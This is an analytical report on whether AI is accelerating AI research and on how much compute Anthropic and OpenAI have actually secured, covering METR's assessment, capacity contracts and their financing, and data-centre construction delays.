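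Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model around the chips that AI researchers run on. Standard growth models treat all research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

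An explosion in AI progress on a fixed stock of chips needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly, and the slower one sets the pace. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be spread over all of it, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Capability is still uneven. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference.

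Tadepalli measures each condition as a return that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The estimate for capability is 3.45, based largely on how fast AI's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) has grown. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. Both estimates are very uncertain. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of simulations, and an explosion occurred in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the simulations draw on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

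Even if experiments needed no chips, chips would limit automated research because they limit how many AI researchers a developer can run. By design, the model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so a shortage of experiments would be a further obstacle that the 49% doesn't include. The efficiency estimate may also be too high if the number of chips is fixed. It divides past efficiency gains by the growth in research staff, but those staff also had more chips to experiment with every year.

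### Has AI labour sped up research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a developer's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They tracked progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

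Other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the question of chips, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

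If METR's estimate is right, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. With training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, twice the usual pace on a log scale would be 144-fold growth in effective compute. If chips still supply only fourfold growth, efficiency must grow 36-fold, about 3.3 times its old pace on a log scale. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of two to three times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between compute and labour, with equal weights. Output is then the square root of the product of compute and labour, so doubling or tripling it with the same experiment compute takes four or nine times the labour. Cotra therefore estimates that AI has sped up labour four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold by now, since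 the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could triple research output on the same experiment compute. METR's finding would therefore be good evidence against a very low elasticity if experiment compute had grown no faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments.

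Tadepalli addresses this gap in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, and the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If Anthropic scaled research compute in step with the boost to labour, AI labour accounts for only 55% of their joint effect. METR's 80% then divides into 44% for AI labour and 36% for the extra chips.

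This argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, and no public figures show what it actually did. It also assumes that each extra chip cost no more than the last, which is doubtful for 2026, when chip rents were rising and Anthropic was rationing customers' usage. If extra chips did cost more, Anthropic would have added fewer of them, and AI labour would deserve more of the credit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one Anthropic researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". If many of Anthropic's researchers would say the same, AI labour has replaced human coding and made chips more valuable.

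AI labour may also have contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Progress in Anthropic's models didn't roughly double in speed until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have gone through the same transition a year later. Since reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, the speedup would then have come from using chips better through a new method, with little help from AI labour.

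METR's own results give this some support. It accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what we would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. Hiring may also have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. But a late arrival of reinforcement learning at Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's *pretraining* loss began to fall much faster in 2026. A one-off change of method should also leave Anthropic on a steeper but steady trend, whereas AI that improves AI research should make the trend steeper again in 2027.

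Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own research, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

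Things may have changed at DeepMind within weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps the lab release models more often, which can happen while capability rises steadily. The October report deserves more weight because it relies on an index tracked over time, whereas an executive whose lab has just released four models in seven weeks has every reason to sound confident. Its finding is also what we would expect if writing code had never been the main constraint on DeepMind's research.

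## What do capacity contracts commit each side to?

Developers now arrange most of their compute years ahead. News reports usually give a contract's largest possible value, but the buyer can be committed to paying only a small fraction of that. An outsider would need to know the quantity, price, delivery date and chip generation to work out how much compute a contract will provide. Most contracts fix only some of these, and many let one side leave early.

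The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its main obligations in 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI has made no such filing.

### Cloud contracts

Under a cloud contract, the developer uses the provider's chips in data centres the provider runs. In the firmest kind, the developer promises to spend a minimum amount and owes it even if it uses less. Anthropic has three such contracts, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives their terms as of 2 November.

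| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Breach by Microsoft, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |

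If Anthropic spent only $100 billion with Google, it would still have to pay the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Because it pays either way, using the last of the chips costs nothing extra, so Anthropic will almost certainly use whatever Google delivers.

However, the minimum is set in dollars, so the number of chips it buys depends on the price. Spending $16.5 billion a year would rent about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at about $1.35 per hour each, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's 2025 contracts. It would rent about 420,000 at the roughly $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026. Anthropic probably pays much closer to the lower price, but it has blacked out many prices and quantities in the contracts it published.

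Contracts with smaller cloud companies are less certain, because these suppliers often still have to find the money or the building. In August 2026 Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, which had launched about a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Nscale, a British cloud company, has promised Anthropic only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If Lambda, another supplier, fails to secure a lease on a facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found both terms in the November filing, as described in *Anthropic, Amended*.

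### Leases, chip orders and "up to" deals

An equipment lease gives a developer the use of particular chips for a fixed term, often five years. It fixes the number and generation of chips, so it makes future compute easier to predict than a cloud minimum does. The developer bears the risk that better chips will come out during the lease. Anthropic is leasing chips through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and manage the buildings. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

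A data-centre lease covers the building and its power supply, usually for ten years or more. The tenant starts paying when the landlord delivers the building, and chooses the chips separately. Anthropic secures data-centre space early but puts off its chip orders "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing. This lets it wait for newer chips, but an outsider who knows Anthropic has leased a gigawatt for 2028 can't tell how much computing that gigawatt will support.

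Some companies buy chips outright. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon order Nvidia chips years ahead, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*. A purchase order normally names the chip and the quantity, but the delivery date depends on the manufacturer. Companies rarely publish their cancellation terms. During a shortage, the main consequence of cancelling may be that the buyer loses its place in the queue.

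Further up the supply chain, chip designers such as Nvidia pay manufacturers in advance for a share of future output. Prepayment partly protects the manufacturer if it builds a production line and the orders don't come. The designer gets priority, but it may lose money if it can't sell the chips. An AI developer usually benefits only indirectly, because it still has to buy or rent the finished chips from the designer or a cloud company.

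A contract for "up to" a certain amount of capacity is partly an option. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips, with the first deliveries due in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. By November Anthropic was telling investors that the purchase still depended on pricing, financing and other terms. Because the companies haven't settled the price, they have committed to rather little, and the 2 gigawatts is best read as a maximum.

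The same caution applies to a larger agreement for TPUs, which Google and other suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, but the amount depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it and what it costs. Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

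### How Anthropic financed a gigawatt of TPUs

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion. It wanted more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which would cost almost four times that revenue. Epoch AI has traced how Anthropic got the TPUs without paying up front.

Anthropic first promised to lease the TPUs for five years. AI XPV Platform, a separate company set up for this deal, then borrowed against that promise. It uses the money to buy the racks (cabinets full of chips) and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. The company holds only the racks, the lease and the debt, so lenders can see exactly what secures their loan.

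Investors led by Apollo-managed funds, with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion. They release it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If deliveries run late, the lenders pay out later too, which limits how much debt builds up before the hardware securing it arrives.

The debt has three parts, or tranches, which differ in who gets paid first and in whether Broadcom, the TPU supplier, covers losses.

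| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom's promise is called a backstop. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays them whatever they are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion.

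Suppose Anthropic defaults when AI XPV Platform has borrowed the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it. If the racks sell for $12 billion, the A lenders receive all of it and Broadcom pays them the missing $18 billion, while the B lenders lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sell for $32 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the B lenders get $2 billion back. The A lenders would lose principal only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. So the A lenders rely mostly on Broadcom's credit, and only the B lenders take on much of the risk that Anthropic defaults and its chips resell for too little.

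The B lenders' rate is 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 lenders' rate, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch treats this gap as an upper limit on the backstop's value, since the A2 lenders also get paid first.

The backstop guarantees the lenders' money but not Anthropic's compute. After a default, the racks would probably keep running for Broadcom or a new owner, so Anthropic would have fewer chips while the world's total stayed the same.

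Broadcom has also offered Anthropic credit directly. Under a March 2026 agreement, an Anthropic subsidiary that leases equipment from Broadcom can pay its quarterly rent with notes (promises to pay later), up to a total of $42 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion of rent paid with a 9% note would grow to about $1.3 billion in three years. Anthropic can use this credit to keep its chips when it is short of cash, but it will owe more later.

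### The buildings for those chips

Anthropic gets data centres for the TPUs through Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack has leased five sites with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Five groups of lenders have put up about $15.2 billion for construction, or roughly $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Borrowing for the chips was about three times as much per gigawatt.

Each site has its own project company, which borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack. The sites range from 168 megawatts at Abernathy to 430 at Meridian Arc. At Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site that Epoch describes in detail, each party has promised something different:

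- TeraWulf, the developer, has promised to fund the completion of the buildings.
- Fluidstack has promised to pay rent for ten years from the delivery of each building, and can extend the lease twice by five years.
- Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for services such as running the site.
- Google has promised to support the rent if Fluidstack defaults, in return for rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

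If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. But Google's promise takes effect only when the lease begins, so lenders depend on TeraWulf for protection if the building is never finished. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, well above the A2 rate, and Epoch thinks this reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

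Google's promise wouldn't automatically take effect if Anthropic defaulted. Google would owe nothing if Fluidstack found another tenant or paid the rent from other income. Whether Fluidstack could do so would depend on how scarce powered data-centre space was at the time.

The building leases also run at least twice as long as the chip lease. When the chip lease ends after five years, someone will have to decide what to put in these data centres next, and Fluidstack will still owe rent whether or not Anthropic wants the space.

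### The SpaceX rental

Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's chips is much looser. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's share prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The figure in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) assumes the deal runs its full length. SpaceX's final prospectus added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Anthropic had therefore promised about six months of rent, including the notice period. That is at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure.

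The two companies have since greatly expanded the deal. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either company can still end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but neither can give that notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If one of them gives notice as early as it can, the agreements end by early April and the end of May. Anthropic would then owe less than $19 billion for the period from December until the agreements end, about 15% of the $120.5 billion.

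In a shortage, the right to end a contract is worth more to the seller than to the buyer. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $5.30 per chip-hour for some 325,000 chips, less than half of Google's rate, though Google was probably getting newer chips. SpaceX can demand more or take its chips back if rents rise, and Anthropic can go elsewhere if they fall, so the rental will last until 2029 only if both companies keep preferring it to their alternatives.

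In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, just over half of its $9.9 billion compute bill, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic named this as a main cause of its operating loss that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It didn't name the supplier, but most of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX, which earned $5.03 billion that quarter from a single customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

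Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased sites open. If SpaceX gave notice first, in January, Anthropic would have about three months to replace the chips covered by the first agreement.

### How much have they promised?

The most widely quoted total for Anthropic's compute deals is $517 billion, from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A Chinese summary by 龙, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, adds that the deals cover at least 14.8 gigawatts, of which Amazon and Google supply 11. The count combines public statements with earlier press reports. Anthropic's own filing of 10 November gives a much higher figure of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

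| Developer | Total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 14.8 gigawatts, up to $517 billion | Deals announced or reported between October 2025 and early September 2026 |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, in the November filing |
| Anthropic | $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| OpenAI | 30 gigawatts | Target for 2030 |
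| OpenAI | About $750 billion | OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030 |
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | Signed contracts at face value |

Anthropic's total rose partly because it signed more deals after the September count. The SpaceX rental grew from $45 billion to as much as $120.5 billion. The filing also covers obligations that run to 2045. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and about half, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030.

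The near-term part is also firmer. In the previous version of the filing, which put the total at $895.4 billion, Anthropic disclosed that $213.8 billion depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a building, or could be cancelled. Only $4.3 billion of that was due within a year, out of $69.8 billion due in that period. So conditional or cancellable deals made up about 6% of the first year's payments and about a quarter of everything after it. The 6% probably understates what could disappear, because either company could end the SpaceX rental four months before the first year is over, and two months of that rent would come to more than $4.3 billion.

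OpenAI's figures are a goal and a forecast, and neither is binding. It gave investors the 30-gigawatt goal in April 2026, and in August it raised the forecast from $665 billion to $750 billion. OpenAI's power use would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year to get from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 at the end of 2030, which is much slower than the yearly tripling of recent years.

The $730.4 billion figure for OpenAI comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) by AIStockWire, a site that tracks compute contracts. The total includes about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, but it found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's. OpenAI's contracts may be just as strict, but outsiders can't tell how much of the $730.4 billion it could avoid paying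 until it publishes a filing like Anthropic's.

### Does financing now limit growth?

The TPU and Fluidstack deals are good evidence that it doesn't, at least for the leading developers. Lenders put up almost $50 billion, including $4.5 billion without any backstop, and much of the total came before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone now want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

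Anthropic also has plenty of money for the near future. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Together, these were about twice what it owed for the following year. It was willing to pay extra for short-term compute, which a company short of money would try to avoid.

There are good reasons to doubt that this can continue at a much larger scale. Broadcom's maximum exposure is $29 billion for a little over a gigawatt. At the same ratio, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt and $580 billion of backstops. The exposure shrinks as developers pay their rent, so Broadcom wouldn't carry all of it at once, but the total is still far too large for lenders to treat a supplier's promise as nearly risk-free. Lenders would have to accept more risk from the developers, and the 8.5% on the B tranche suggests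 they would charge considerably more for it.

The developers' income is also less secure than their bills. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The payments it had committed to make in the year after September slightly exceeded its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it needs to keep growing or draw on its savings.

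Some of the financing offered to Anthropic would be hardest to get when the company needed it most. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but can defer some if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. A fall in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's revenue and the resale value of its chips at the same time, and would also hurt Broadcom and Google. Their backstops are therefore weakest in the situation they are meant for, although both companies have other businesses to rely on.

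Smaller suppliers may already be short of money. Anthropic warned investors in November that some of its providers depend on outside financing, and that if that financing failed, it might receive capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. A week earlier, Musk wrote that debt markets were almost closed to companies without substantial income from businesses other than AI data centres. He competes with those companies for customers, so his remark is weak evidence, but the financing conditions in the Nscale and AMD contracts suggest the same risk.

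Financing probably doesn't limit Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026. If either company borrowed another $50 billion now, it could outbid other users for existing chips, but it couldn't get many more made in 2027 because TSMC's most advanced production lines are already full. Financing is more likely to become a limit from 2028, when Anthropic will depend much more on suppliers that still have to raise money.

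## How much contracted capacity arrives, and when?

A signed and financed contract gives a developer no compute until someone finishes the building, connects the power and installs the chips. Early in 2026, one group of analysts expected up to half of the large data centres planned for that year to open late. In June, another group dismissed that figure and said its own forecast had hardly changed. The two groups disagree mostly because they start counting projects at different stages.

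### From announcement to working chips

| Stage | What has happened | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has named a site, a size and a date | Press releases, requests for a grid connection |
| Signed | A customer has agreed to lease or buy the capacity | Share prospectuses and other company filings |
| Financed | Lenders or owners have committed the construction money | Loan terms, company accounts |
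| Under construction | Builders have cleared land and put up the first structures | Permits, satellite images |
| Powered | The site can run and cool its computing equipment | Chillers and generators in satellite images |
| In use | A developer is running work on the chips | Mostly company statements |

The order can vary, since some companies start to build before they have a tenant.

Most capacity drops out at the first stage, because announcing a data centre costs almost nothing. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, nearly five times the state's record demand. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis regard 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand there as phantom. They take a project seriously once it has at least two of land, a defined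 source of power, and permits. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which draws on weekly satellite monitoring, shows a similar pattern for a single year. Developers claimed that nearly 600 projects totalling more than 30 gigawatts would open in 2026, but by April SynMax thought about 200 projects totalling 10 gigawatts were likely to.

Capacity that a frontier developer has signed for is much firmer. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Because leases start on delivery, this figure roughly measures what Anthropic has ordered but not received. Some of this capacity may never arrive, because about a quarter of Anthropic's obligations beyond the first year depend on conditions or allow cancellation.

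The dispute about 2026 was over how much capacity was already under construction. Sightline Climate, a research firm, counted at least 16 gigawatts planned worldwide for the year but only 5 under construction. Large sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the projects to be late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late, but Sightline had counted only nine cancellations.

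Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. They suspect that Sightline mainly tracks publicly announced megaprojects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its end-of-2026 forecast by about 1% for the big cloud companies' own North American sites, and by less than 5% for sites that other firms build and rent out.

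SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, and a forecast that hasn't changed can still be wrong. But independent estimates support its complaint about coverage. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2025, while SynMax estimated about 11 gigawatts in the United States alone. If outside estimates differ this much for a completed year, an exact share of late projects for the current year deserves little weight.

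About two-thirds of the capacity announced for a given year probably won't arrive that year, mostly because the projects were never ready to build. Once construction starts, cancellations seem to be rare and delays are the usual problem. A Financial Times analysis of SynMax data, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, found that about 40% of AI sites looked likely to be more than three months late, though the companies denied it.

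The last step, putting delivered chips into use, has become faster. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI.

### Tracking construction from outside

Analysts estimate a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the chillers must remove heat about as fast as the chips draw power. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers at that data center in August 2025 and inferred about 200 megawatts of cooling, or 1.7 megawatts per chiller. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

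The method is approximate because high-resolution images are sporadic and weather can hide a site from the satellites that pass more often. Epoch AI warns that a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time Epoch's records first put it above 1. An analyst also can't tell from the chillers who is using the chips or whether the halls are full.

Public tracking covers only the largest sites. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that Epoch's database covered 5.2 million operating H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, about 26% of Epoch's estimate of the world total. Outsiders may therefore know little about most of the compute that developers have under contract, even if they follow a famous campus month by month.

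### Promised and actual dates

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power. Facility power includes cooling and other overheads, and is about 1.3 times the power for computing equipment. To estimate facility power, the last column below multiplies the equipment figures in Epoch AI's latest ranking by 1.3.

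| Site | Main user | Forecast date for 1 GW | Facility power in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | January 2026 | About 1.35 GW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI and Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1.6 GW |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | March 2026 | Under 0.9 GW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | May 2026 | About 0.9 GW |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | July 2026 | About 1.1 GW |

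Fayetteville and Prometheus were at least half a year behind the forecast. Abilene had barely passed 1 gigawatt, and a ratio slightly lower than 1.3 would put it below that. The combined total was closer to the forecast. If all five sites had kept to schedule, they would have had at least 5 gigawatts by July. They had roughly that much by November, because growth at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 made up for the late sites.

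Colossus 2 is the best example of a site arriving early, at least by the industry's usual standards. xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis on 7 March 2025 and had 119 chillers on site less than six months later. It got power quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that civil-rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI was running the turbines without permits. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, the state regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The NAACP then asked for an emergency order to shut them down, and xAI responded that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A court could therefore still shut down capacity that developers are already using.

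Forecasts for those five sites were relatively easy because large parts of them were already standing. Promises made before construction have been less reliable. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 25 megawatts in New Jersey by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and fitting the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 25 megawatts arrived around October and the full 50 in January or February 2026. Ten or eleven months is fast for such a building, but at the end of 2025 Nebius had only about a quarter of the 100 megawatts DataOne had promised.

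The data-centre company Vantage promised to deliver a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, in the second half of 2026. In August 2025, SynMax's *Data Center Expansion in Focus* reported that the land had not yet been cleared. According to Index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time*, only one of six planned building sites showed clear progress in April 2026, and SynMax estimated that the first building would be handed over in December 2027 at the earliest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the campus, which OpenAI will use, will reach 2 gigawatts in late 2028.

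### How a well-funded site loses two years

Shackelford is part of Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Another Stargate campus, in New Mexico, had a tenant and plenty of money, but its power supply depended on a series of permits.

Oracle planned two gas-fired power plants for the campus, each projected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which a stricter permit applies. State regulators calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. After about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and extended their review by three months. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which pollute far less but still need gas. The only planned pipeline crossed state land, and the state refused to let it through. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route, so gas could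 not arrive by the contract's August date.

On 10 June Oracle still told investors it would hand over capacity in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there in late 2028. Together with the 4.2 million projected for Shackelford, that is more than five times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If both sites slip by another six months, most of the compute they would have given OpenAI in 2028 will arrive in 2029.

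The same causes of delay recur across projects. A grid connection can take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Some large makers of transformers and turbines have sold the output of their main production lines three to four years ahead, and one transformer component takes three to five years to arrive. Project executives also complain of a severe shortage of electricians and other skilled workers. At a Core Scientific site in Denton, Texas, a redesign of Nvidia's GB200 forced changes to the building, and permits and weather also caused problems. High memory prices have also delayed some clusters.

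Local opposition is the hardest of these to judge. Knuhtsen and colleagues pointed out in June that the county bans enacted by spring 2026 covered places with no data centres, and that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. In November, Democrats won the midterm elections after many of them, including the next governor of Texas, had campaigned for tighter scrutiny of data centres. The Abilene and Shackelford sites are both in Texas. US shares lost about $2.5 trillion in a day on fears of slower construction, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026). Investors may have overreacted, but opposition now reaches states that are important to the buildout.

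### Plans change in both directions

OpenAI's capacity figures don't form a single rising forecast, because they variously count power that is committed, planned, identified or running. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* dates a commitment to 10 gigawatts to January 2025. By that September, Stargate had about 7 gigawatts planned, and the partners hoped to have all 10 committed by year's end, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). OpenAI was running 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In April 2026 it told investors that it had identified over 8 gigawatts and planned 30 by 2030, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

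OpenAI's most useful target is its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, because it refers to working capacity and comes soon enough to check. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example, which would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Even if OpenAI ended 2026 with the 5 to 6 gigawatts that outside forecasters expect, it would have to add about 6 more in 2027.

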